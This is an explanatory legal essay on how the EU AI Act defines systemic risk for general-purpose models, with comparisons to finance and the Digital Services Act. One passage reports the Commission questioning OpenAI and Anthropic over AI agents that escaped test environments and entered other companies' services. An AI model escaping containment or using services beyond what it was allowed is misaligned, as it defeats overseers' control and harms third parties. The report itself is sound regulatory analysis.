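# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities and harm "propagated at scale across the value chain"

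## General-purpose models, the value chain and the idea of systemic risk

Systemic risk is the legal category the European Union uses to regulate the most serious dangers of the most capable AI models. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Most of the Act covers products and their uses. It bans a few practices and sets conditions for AI in fields such as hiring, credit and medicine. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of these products run on, and it gives providers of models "with systemic risk" extra duties. Lawmakers added the concept late, as Carey recounts in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), after ChatGPT had disrupted negotiations over a draft that was already almost two years old.

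Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of the capabilities of the most advanced models and a significant impact "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Understanding this definition requires knowing who is in the value chain and what "systemic" meant in finance, where the term was in use long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Models, systems and the companies in between

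A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The full definition, on the *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission, in its published answers on those guidelines, compares this to the amount of computation typically used to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one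 below it may be general enough.

A model turns an input into an output. Before a hospital can use one, somebody has to add a chat window, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a patient database, and the result is an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The Act treats models and systems in different chapters, and it attaches systemic risk only to models. Carey calls this a blind spot because harm happens where people and systems interact, and a system that causes harm may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. This criticism seems right for harms that depend heavily on the setting, such as unfair loan decisions, but it is less persuasive for a dangerous ability that a user could draw out of the same model through almost any product.

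Suppose a laboratory in California trains a large model and sells access to it in Europe through a programming interface (API). Customers' software sends text to the laboratory's servers and gets an answer back, while the model stays on those servers. The laboratory is the *provider* because it developed the model and places it on the market under its own name. It needs an authorised representative in the EU but not an office there. Offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app would also count as placing it on the market.

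A software company in Lyon pays for access to a laboratory's model and builds two products with it. One drafts hospital discharge letters from patients' records, and the other helps banks judge loan applications. Because the company has integrated the model into AI systems, it is a *downstream provider*. The laboratory must give it documentation on what the model is meant to do, which uses are prohibited, how to connect to it, and what kind of data it was trained on. If the company trains the model further, it does not normally become the provider of a new one unless, on the Commission's reading, this takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. If the company suspects that the laboratory is neglecting its duties, it can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes this channel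 as narrower and more technical than the public complaints tool.

The hospital and the bank are *deployers*, organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The term excludes people who use a chatbot for private purposes. The doctor who reads the draft letter and the loan officer who reads the assessment are at the end of the chain. The patient and the loan applicant may never use the product, but they bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

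The rules take effect at different times along the value chain. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the timetable as amended in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems apply to creditworthiness assessment from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, which would include the hospital's tool if that tool counts as a medical device. The laboratory at the top of the chain already has duties in force, but the bank's lending tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until the December 2027 date.

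Real chains are more complicated than this one. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot is both the provider of the model and the downstream provider of the system, since Article 3's definition of a downstream provider includes companies that integrate their own model. The word "chain" is also slightly misleading, because one model may underlie hundreds of applications, which makes the structure closer to a tree. The Act uses the term "value chain" without defining it, and the term is not among the 68 definitions that Article 3 originally contained.

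### What follows from classification

Under Article 51, as amended (European Commission, *Article 51*), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in the systemic-risk class, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model is either in the class or outside it, with no grades within the class. Carey points out that this differs from the rest of the Act, where duties increase in steps with the danger of the use.

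If it does, the provider has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
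- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack. A thief who copied the model would escape whatever safeguards the provider had built around it.

The first two duties depend on what "systemic risk" means. Under Article 55, a provider need not look for dangers that fall outside the definition. The duty to report incidents does not have the same limit. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, among other things, to the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health, so a single death is enough, even if the harm does not spread. A provider may therefore have to report a harm that it never had to assess beforehand as a systemic risk, although the definition concerns incidents with AI *systems*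 and fits a duty on model providers only loosely.

Until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A provider that uses its own methods instead must show the Commission that they are adequate. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from these duties. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation requirements, but not if the model has systemic risk.

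The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Enforcement by the AI Office, the Commission's department for supervising general-purpose models, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer, until 2 August 2027. The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The corrective measures can go as far as making a provider take its model off the market, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

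The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider has a right to be heard before any fine is imposed. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers to a request for information. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a one-time penalty.

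So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers before the Office. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In early November the Commission questioned two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, again, this time about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other companies' services. It asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies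 had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that formal investigations were possible.

### What "systemic" meant in finance

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk in general as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but does not give a formula. Analysts often multiply the two, which makes a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths equal to a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths, at ten expected deaths each. The definition does not depend on how the harm comes about, so an explosion and an epidemic can be equally large risks even though only the epidemic spreads. The difference between a systemic risk and a merely large one must therefore come from the word "systemic" and its definition.

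Financial economists gave "systemic risk" its usual meaning, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this history and quotes three relevant definitions. The American banking scholars Kaufman and Scott defined systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. Carey quotes more of the passage, where the sign of such a breakdown is "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts". The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasised sequence, with an event setting off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". The EU's own financial definition is in Regulation 1092/2010, which set up a board to monitor the stability of the financial system. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that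 could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

If a big bank lost €20 billion to fraud and closed, the harm would be very large but not systemic under any of the three definitions. Shareholders would lose their investment, some depositors would lose savings, and thousands of employees would lose their jobs. But the other banks would open as usual the next morning, and customers would move their accounts.

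In a contrasting hypothetical case, a small bank with €1 billion in deposits fails. Customers of a neighbouring bank cannot tell whether it is any sounder, so they withdraw their money. Like every bank, it keeps only a fraction of its deposits in cash and has lent out most of the rest. To pay its customers it sells bonds quickly, which pushes down the price of the same bonds held by other banks. Banks that had lent to the first bank write off their loans. More banks fail, the survivors stop lending, and firms with no connection to the first bank cannot pay wages. Something like this happened in the 1930s, when, as Hacker and colleagues note, failures of local banks set off cascades across the financial system. The initial loss is a twentieth of the loss in the fraud case, but this case is systemic because the failure spreads to other banks and firms.

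Even in finance, a chain of successive losses is one well-known way for a system to fail, but not obviously the only one. Suppose that every bank in a country relies on the same payment software, and the software breaks down. All the banks stop at once, though no bank has caused another to fail. This is plainly a breakdown of an entire system in which the parts move together, so it meets Kaufman and Scott's definition, and it meets the EU's if the damage to the economy is serious enough. It fits Schwarcz's definition badly unless further losses follow. All of these definitions involve a system whose collapse is more than the sum of its members' losses.

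That shared element is harder to find in AI. Carey describes financial systemic risk as arising within a set of institutions that depend on each other. Hacker and colleagues also allow for shocks from outside, but the loss still spreads through the institutions' dependence on each other. Carey argues that much of the risk from general-purpose models comes instead from how a model interacts with society, which has no balance sheet through which to trace a loss. The nearest counterpart that Hacker and colleagues offer is a single, widely adopted model that, if its outputs were biased, would cause errors in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. This resembles the payment software more than the bank run. The Lyon company's hospital and lending products both go wrong because they run on the same model, not because one product's failure spreads to the other.

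In its notice on the start of enforcement, the European Commission says the extra duties for the most advanced models address "risks of large-scale harm", with examples including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. This plain-language description refers only to the size of the harm. The legal definition refers to size, in the words "significant impact", and also to propagation across the value chain. One person with one account might use a model to cause damage on the scale of a disaster, without a cascade of failing companies or a flaw repeated across hundreds of products. The Commission's description does not settle whether a harm must spread to be systemic or need only be very large.

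## What Article 3(65) says, and what "propagated" can refer to

The legal definition of systemic risk is one sentence of about sixty words. The English text of 2024, as the European Commission reproduces it in its online guide, has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (the specificity requirement).
- It must be a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market".
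- The impact must arise "due to their reach, or due to" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be actual or reasonably foreseeable.
- The sentence ends with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" (the propagation requirement).

Whether one misuser or one faulty model can create a systemic risk depends mostly on the last part of the definition, whose grammar is unclear. The earlier parts also matter because they limit what the last part can reasonably mean.

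### Risks specific to the most capable models

Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act contains no list of abilities and no minimum score, so a model can only be measured against other advanced models. Carey calls the definition recursive for this reason. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which an older model can drop out of the class because competitors have released better ones, even though neither the model nor its use has changed. If progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which count as the most advanced.

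Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any of the following" conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. On its face, then, capability is enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65), because a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards would be as capable as its rivals but pose no real systemic risk. The wording of Article 51 is against them, but the procedure supports them. As Carey notes, a provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that its "specific characteristics" should keep it out of the class. This option would be pointless if capability alone were enough. A provider can therefore use the definition to contest classification, and a provider that stays in the class needs it to know which dangers Article 55 obliges it to assess.

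The word "specific" has at least three possible meanings, according to Hacker and colleagues. Under the strictest, a category of risk counts only if the most advanced models alone present it. Older models can already contribute something to categories such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers that people associate with frontier models.

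The level reading compares amounts of risk instead. Risk under Article 3(2) combines probability and severity, so a danger that exists without frontier models can still be specific to them if they make it markedly greater. Suppose, using invented figures, that a biological attack would kill 10,000 people. The chance of an attack is 2 in 100,000 per year with help from an older model and 1 in 10,000 with help from a frontier model. Expected deaths rise from 0.2 a year to 1, and this fivefold increase is specific to the frontier model. Now suppose that bad medical advice causes 50 expected deaths a year with either model. That danger is fifty times larger, but it is not specific to frontier models and so not systemic. Hacker and colleagues accept this consequence. They require a "significant" increase over less advanced models, but neither they nor the Act sets a numerical threshold.

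The widest reading covers any risk that arises from a capability the most advanced models have, whether or not weaker models share it. Writing text and generating images would count, so large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) could qualify as systemic risks without any comparison between models.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer wording this open, because weaker models also do serious damage. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures, and old AI systems in banks that keep failing. They still conclude that the level reading prevails. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training computation, which would make little sense if the ability to write a paragraph were enough. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat these capabilities as particular to the most advanced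 models, and the Code of Practice names narrower ones, such as offensive cyber capabilities. Recital 110, which explains systemic risk in the Act's preamble, says that such risks increase with a model's capabilities. This fits the level reading better than the category reading, which is all or nothing. The level reading therefore seems the best reading of the present text.

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is not always easy to apply. Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both old models by now, and other research in which the rate falls with size and with each generation. Measured by frequency alone, the risk is lower in the most advanced models. A better model may make its errors more convincing, so that more people act on them, but Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to recognizing hallucination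 as a systemic risk on this basis. The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies anyway, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes. That reason is weak because wide use is a matter of reach, which the definition treats separately, and a harm that grows with the number of customers has more to do with a model's popularity than with its capabilities.

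The level reading also has an awkward effect when a dangerous capability becomes common. Once a free model can do what only frontier models could do a year earlier, frontier models add less to the danger, and less of the risk is specific to them. Wide availability then counts against a finding of systemic risk, even though the propagation requirement is about some kind of spread. A risk can still meet both requirements, because a capability can exist in a single model that hundreds of products are built on. But together the requirements fit a rare capability with wide distribution much better than one that every developer has matched.

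### An impact on the Union market

The requirement of market impact fits poorly with the definition's references to public health and fundamental rights. On a narrow reading, only economic or commercial damage counts. Hacker and colleagues trace this reading to the Act's origins in product safety law and to its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to support the internal market. On this reading, a model that helped spread lies about election candidates would not pose a systemic risk if it had no measurable effect on trade, even if it did great damage to a democracy.

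They prefer a broad reading in which the Union market is a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights among its basic rules. On this reading, a serious attack on those rights is an impact on the market. The Act's purpose supports this, since Article 1 includes the protection of fundamental rights. The definition also supports it, because the impact can arise "due to" negative effects on those rights. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because the market impact is still a separate element that somebody has to show. If every serious harm to rights were automatically an impact on the market, the words "on the Union market" would add little beyond locating the impact in Europe.

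Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and does not mention the market. Both laws rest on Article 114, though the AI Act has a second basis in data protection. Palumbo argues that it may make no practical difference whether a large societal harm affects the market directly or indirectly. Palumbo also doubts that the seemingly closed list of protected interests excludes much, because "society as a whole" is vague enough to include long-term consequences of AI such as unemployment and inequality.

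For catastrophes, the choice between the readings hardly matters. A released pathogen or a long power cut would close workplaces and interrupt deliveries within days, which is an economic impact. Even discrimination has measurable economic costs. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring software keeps people out of jobs that suit them and that biased credit scoring restricts their access to capital. The narrow reading would mainly exclude harms to reputation, privacy or public debate that have no clear price. It would still cover a disaster caused by one person.

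### Wide use as one route among two

A significant impact can arise from "their reach" or from negative effects. "Their" is plural, so it must refer to the models or their capabilities rather than to the singular "risk", and "reach" must mean how widely they are used. The "or" means that either is enough, so a model with forty customers can qualify if the foreseeable damage is serious enough.

Palumbo also concludes that a provider with few customers can generate systemic risks, and calls this a significant difference from the DSA, where a platform's duties depend on the size of its audience. The argument relies on the Act's references to high-impact capabilities and computing power. The criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission can use to designate further models, are similarly divided. Some concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training data and training computation,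 while others concern its business users and end users.

Someone who relies on the reach route still has to identify a harm, because Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of harm. A popular model that did only good would have a significant impact on the market, but it would not pose a risk under that definition.

The "or" also means that a model with few users must be able to satisfy the propagation requirement in at least some cases. If a risk could be "propagated at scale across the value chain" only when many companies and people were already using the model, every systemic risk would need wide reach, and the alternative route through negative effects would have no function. EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect.

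### The noun that propagates

In the English sentence, "that can be propagated" could refer to the *risk* at the beginning, the *impact* on the market in the middle, or the negative *effects* towards the end. The verb does not settle which, because "can" has the same form in the singular and the plural. The comma between the list of protected interests and the final words slightly favours one of the more distant nouns, but it is too weak a basis for a legal argument.

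Commentators use the nouns almost interchangeably. In Carey's paraphrase, risks spread through the AI ecosystem and their impact grows as a result. Hacker and colleagues treat propagation as a property of the risk in one place and write about negative effects that propagate in another. They also quote the definition with an "and" before "that can be propagated", which the official text does not have. The added "and" makes the final words one more property of the risk, while the official text leaves open what those words refer to.

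If "propagated" referred to "effects", propagation would be required only when the impact arose from negative effects, not from reach. This makes some sense, since a widely used model has already spread and a second test of spread would add little. But the requirement would then matter only for models with few users, whose harmful effects would have to be able to spread on their own.

The German text is clearer. *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), a commentary on the Act's definitions, reprints it. The definition ends with the relative clause *die sich … verbreiten können* ("which can spread"). The verb *können* is plural and *Risiko* is singular, so the risk cannot be what spreads. The clause comes directly after *erhebliche Auswirkungen auf den Unionsmarkt* ("significant impacts on the Union market"), and a German reader would naturally connect it with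 *Auswirkungen*, the impacts. The word for negative consequences, *Folgen*, is also plural, but it is inside an earlier phrase.

The French text from the Council of the EU supports the opposite reading. It ends with *pouvant être propagé* ("capable of being propagated"), where the masculine singular participle agrees with *risque*, but not with *incidence* (impact), which is feminine, or *effets*, which is plural. The participle would also agree with *marché*, but it makes no sense to speak of propagating a market. Since the German grammar rules out "risk", no literal reading fits both texts.

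All official language versions of an EU law have equal authority. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Bouchereau* (1977) that where versions diverge, a provision must be interpreted by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), it refused to disregard the Danish and Greek versions of a directive merely because few people in the Union spoke those languages. A company relying on the German text of the Act, or a Commission lawyer relying on the French, would therefore still need an argument from the Act's purpose.

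That purpose is preventive, because Article 55 obliges providers to look for systemic risks and reduce them. It counts against any interpretation that would let a provider ignore a grave danger, but it does not by itself settle whether "propagated" refers to the risk or the impact. The choice can matter in practice. Risk is a combination of probability and severity, which cannot literally travel, so a risk that propagates must mean a possibility of harm that arises in more and more places. Each harm could then remain where it occurred. If the impact has to propagate, the disruption itself must be able to spread beyond its first victims or occur in many places.

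### Spread of access, of a flaw and of harm

The choice of noun leaves open what physically or digitally moves. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread in the AI Act as "vertical", from a model into the services and applications that companies build on it, whereas the DSA is about "horizontal" spread among users. But several different things can move down from a model to its users, or outwards from a first incident. The Act has no terms for them, and the differences are easiest to see with examples:

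- **Spread of access:** a usable capability reaches more people. Two hundred companies build a model that can help design a toxin into their apps, and anyone with an account at one of them can try to obtain that help.
- **Spread of a flaw:** many products contain the same defect. An update makes a model misread decimal points, and every hospital tool that runs on it suggests wrong doses.
- **Spread of harm:** damage causes further damage. Malicious code that someone wrote with a model infects a payroll company and then the computers of its clients.

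The spread of access fits the French text well, because the possibility of harm arises wherever the capability is available. The spread of harm fits the German text, in which the impacts themselves spread. The spread of a flaw is compatible with both, because a shared defect creates a danger in every product and can also cause losses at many companies at once. It is also closest to the case Hacker and colleagues describe, in which a single widely adopted model produces biased outputs that cause errors in several sectors.

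These readings treat a single misuser differently. If spread of access is enough, the test is how many people could have obtained the same help, even if only one person abuses the capability, and only once. If a flaw must spread, the misuse counts when it exploits a weakness that many products share, such as a prompt that disables the safeguards in all of them. If the harm must spread, a contagious virus could qualify because it can infect people far from where it was released, but a poison confined to one building would not.

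Even the virus is a problem if one reads "across the value chain" literally. An infection passes from person to person, not from a model provider to a downstream provider and then to a deployer, and most of its victims would never have used the model. The German version makes the difficulty worse because it refers to the *entire* value chain (*gesamte Wertschöpfungskette*), and the French is similar, with *tout au long* ("all along"). An epidemic would affect businesses and users at every level of the chain, but it would affect them as members of the public, regardless of their place in the chain. Literally requiring the harm to spread across the value chain could thus exclude an epidemic, even though it is about the clearest example of a harm that spreads.

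Spread of access avoids this difficulty but has another. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model is by definition one that companies can integrate into many downstream systems. If the possibility of passing a capability on were enough, almost every capability of every such model would satisfy the propagation requirement, and the requirement would exclude hardly anything. The same kind of argument protected models with few users earlier, and here it favours a stricter reading. It is not decisive, because the requirement could still exclude, for example, an accident inside the provider's own laboratory with a model that never reaches a customer. But it seems unlikely that lawmakers added ten words mainly for that case.

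Neither objection is a good reason to choose one kind of spread for all purposes, and the text does not require a single mechanism. A court could read "propagated" as the spread of access in cases of deliberate misuse and as the spread of a flaw in cases of malfunction, as long as it could explain in each case what reaches the rest of the value chain.

### Possible spread, on no stated scale

The definition applies to what *can* be propagated, so nothing needs to have spread yet. A provider that finds a dangerous capability during testing cannot wait to assess the risk until other companies have built the model into their products. This follows from the preventive purpose of Article 55, whose duty to assess risks would come too late if it began only after the harm had spread.

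"Having a significant impact" must include prospective impact, at least where the impact comes from negative effects, although the present tense sounds more demanding. Reasonably foreseeable effects are enough to produce the impact, and an effect that has not happened yet cannot already have disrupted a market.

Article 3(65) requires the negative effects to be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", but the propagation clause has only the word "can", which leaves unclear how likely the spread must be. On a literal reading, a remote possibility would be enough. A more moderate reading would require spread to be realistic, given how the provider releases the model and how well it protects it. If a provider gives access to forty approved organisations and forbids them to resell it, the capability could still reach others if someone stole the model or the provider opened access later. Whether either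 possibility counts depends on how likely spread must be to satisfy "can", and neither the German *können* nor the French *pouvant* specifies a degree of probability. The definition of risk in Article 3(2) partly limits the literal reading, since a very unlikely chain of events contributes little to the level of risk.

"At scale" is just as open to interpretation. Article 3 is more exact about scale when it defines a "widespread infringement" of EU law. Ukrow identifies geography as the defining element of that term: the infringement must have actual or potential effects in at least three member states. The definition of systemic risk specifies no number of countries, companies or victims, so it is unclear whether harm to five large hospital groups would be enough.

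### Recital 110 and the chain reaction in one city

EU lawmakers explain their intentions in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recital 110 lists many examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, lower barriers to developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the possibility that one event starts a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

These examples differ considerably from a failure that spreads from company to company. A major accident can kill thousands of people without causing a second accident. Lower barriers to weapons change who can do something dangerous, so they belong with spread of access. The chain reaction most resembles the bank failures from which the term "systemic risk" is familiar, but it can stop at the edge of a city, whereas Palumbo describes the systemic risks of the AI Act and the DSA as "EU-wide".

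In *Nilsson* (1998) the Court of Justice held that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, is not binding and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. A recital can therefore help a court choose between meanings that an article allows, but it cannot add or remove a condition. The mention of major accidents in Recital 110 cannot by itself make every major accident a systemic risk, because that would remove the propagation requirement from Article 3(65).

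Recital 110 has more influence where the article is ambiguous, and "propagated" is ambiguous in English and inconsistent across the language versions. An interpretation that excluded helping a single misuser build a weapon would make one of the lawmakers' own examples largely meaningless. That example fits the text if "propagated" can refer to the spread of access, because the lower barrier reaches people across the value chain even if only one of them ever builds a weapon. Recital 110 is therefore a good argument for the wider reading for this kind of harm.

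The recital's mention of a chain reaction does not mean that every systemic risk must involve a cascade, though a provider might argue that it does. The chain reaction is only one example in the recital's list, and several of the others need no cascade.

Major accidents are the hardest example to reconcile with the definition. If an AI agent causes an explosion at one chemical plant because of a defect in the underlying model, and other plants use the same model, the spread of the defect can satisfy the propagation requirement even though only one plant has exploded. But if the cause was a combination of settings that no other customer uses, and the damage ended at that site, neither the capability, the defect nor the harm would have a clear path through the value chain. Such an accident would be hard to fit into Article 3(65) however many people it killed, and a recital could not make up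 for the missing propagation.

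## Was the wording taken from platform law? The Digital Services Act and the Grok images

EU lawmakers had regulated systemic risks outside finance before they wrote Article 3(65). The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms to look for and reduce such risks, and several of its phrases reappear almost word for word in the AI Act. If the propagation requirement also came from the DSA, the DSA's approach to spread would be a good guide to what "propagated" means, and a 2025 court judgment on the DSA would matter for AI models too.

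### Large platforms and undefined risks

The DSA's rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This threshold, in Article 33, depends on size alone, so a platform with 44 million users stays outside the rules however much harm it does. When the Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, in April 2023, it had 112 million monthly users in the EU, about two and a half times the threshold, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

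Under Article 34(1), these platforms must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch a function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, sets out the four areas that every assessment must include:

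- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections or public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the algorithm that recommends posts. Independent auditors check whether they comply. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum percentage for model providers.

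CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence, points out that the DSA does not define systemic risk. Griffin objects that the four areas are so broad that almost any dispute about platforms would fit under fundamental rights, and that "civic discourse" is not an established legal term. She also sees a mismatch with the ordinary idea of risk, because a risk is usually a harmful event that may or may not happen, while most of the DSA's areas concern diffuse effects of a platform's everyday business. The AI Act is more conventional here, since a laboratory that estimates the chance of a biological attack is assessing a possible event. That is much harder to say of a platform assessing its own influence on public debate.

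Under the DSA, spread is mainly something a platform must examine. Article 34(2) lists features that can influence a risk, including recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and the "rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content. Suppose a user posts an advertisement for a fake cancer drug. If four people see it, the harm to them may be grave, but the platform's design has contributed little. If the recommendation algorithm shows it to two million people, the platform has increased the danger and can reduce it by changing the algorithm.

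Recital 80 goes further for illegal content. Its example of a significant systemic risk is that "access to illegal content may spread rapidly and widely" through accounts with many followers or other means of amplification. Hacker and colleagues conclude that illegal content counts as systemic only if it involves some dissemination, amplification or propagation. For the other three areas, Article 34(1) requires only "actual or foreseeable negative effects". Because the recital's example is about access spreading, the closest thing to a propagation requirement in the DSA resembles the reading of Article 3(65) under which a usable capability has to reach more people.

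The first official overview of these risks, from late 2025, mostly repeated what the platforms and outside groups had said. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, notes that the platforms reported a risk of users seeing illegal content that sexualises minors. Companies and civil society groups also worried that recommendation algorithms could promote harmful posts because they keep people engaged. Both problems appeared on X a few weeks after the overview.

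### Amazon's argument from banking

Amazon tried to use the financial meaning of "systemic" to exempt its marketplace from the DSA's strictest rules. It argued that banks form a system because their businesses are interconnected, whereas marketplaces do not depend on each other. Trouble at one marketplace cannot spread to the others, Amazon said, so a marketplace cannot pose a systemic risk. The General Court, the lower of the two courts in the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025. According to CJEU (2025), the DSA targets risks to "society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, not risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a system.

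The judgment also addresses Amazon's claim that dangerous products would not "spread" faster on a platform with many users. The judges found no evidence for it and added that a larger number of users means that more people can obtain the products. This reasoning depends on access and does not require a chain reaction. Suppose a marketplace with 60 million users and one with 600,000 both list the same faulty phone charger. Even if sales are slow on both sites, the larger one poses the greater risk because a hundred times as many people can order the charger.

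The judgment is weaker authority on the meaning of "systemic" than these passages suggest. The judges asked only whether lawmakers had made a "manifest error" in treating large marketplaces as a source of systemic risk, a test that leaves lawmakers wide discretion. They did not have to decide whether any particular danger was systemic. The judgment is also not final. Amazon has appealed (MLex, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission won but has also appealed, arguing that the judges should not have allowed Amazon to challenge the DSA's provisions in this way (MLex, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*, 2026).

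Two legal scholars have since disagreed about how much of the comparison with finance remains valid. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo reads the judgment as a break with that comparison. He argues that connections between companies matter only if they increase the scale and impact of a harm, and that people who interpret the DSA by analogy with banking law use the wrong model. Stanescu (2026), one of the people Palumbo criticised, replied in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*. He accepts that the DSA requires no contagion between companies but denies that the judges rejected the comparison altogether. He sees the same style of supervision in both fields, where the law singles out companies whose size makes them dangerous and imposes duties before any harm occurs, and the courts review it leniently because the subject is complex.

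Palumbo and Stanescu disagree less than they seem to, because Palumbo is writing about what makes a *risk* systemic and Stanescu about how authorities supervise the companies that pose it. Stanescu's comparison extends easily to the AI Act, which also singles out a few companies and makes them act in advance, but it doesn't help explain the word "propagated". Palumbo's point is more useful there because it removes one reason for thinking that a systemic risk must involve a cascade.

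If "systemic" requires no contagion in the DSA, as the judgment indicates, it probably requires none in the AI Act, a related law that the EU adopted two years later. But the judges could take the word's meaning from the DSA's recitals because the DSA doesn't define it. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk", and a court could not ignore the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" merely because the DSA lacks them. The General Court's measure of scale is also hard to apply to the AI Act. A significant part of the EU's population means tens of millions of people, whereas recital 110 of the AI Act includes a chain reaction that affects one city.

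### The two texts side by side

A comparison of the wording shows which parts of Article 3(65) have a counterpart in the DSA.

| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Nearest wording in the DSA | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | None; only the platform's *assessment* must be specific to its service | No |
| "significant impact on the Union market" | "systemic risks in the Union" (Article 34(1)) | Slight |
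| "due to their reach" | "due to their reach" (recital 75) | Identical |
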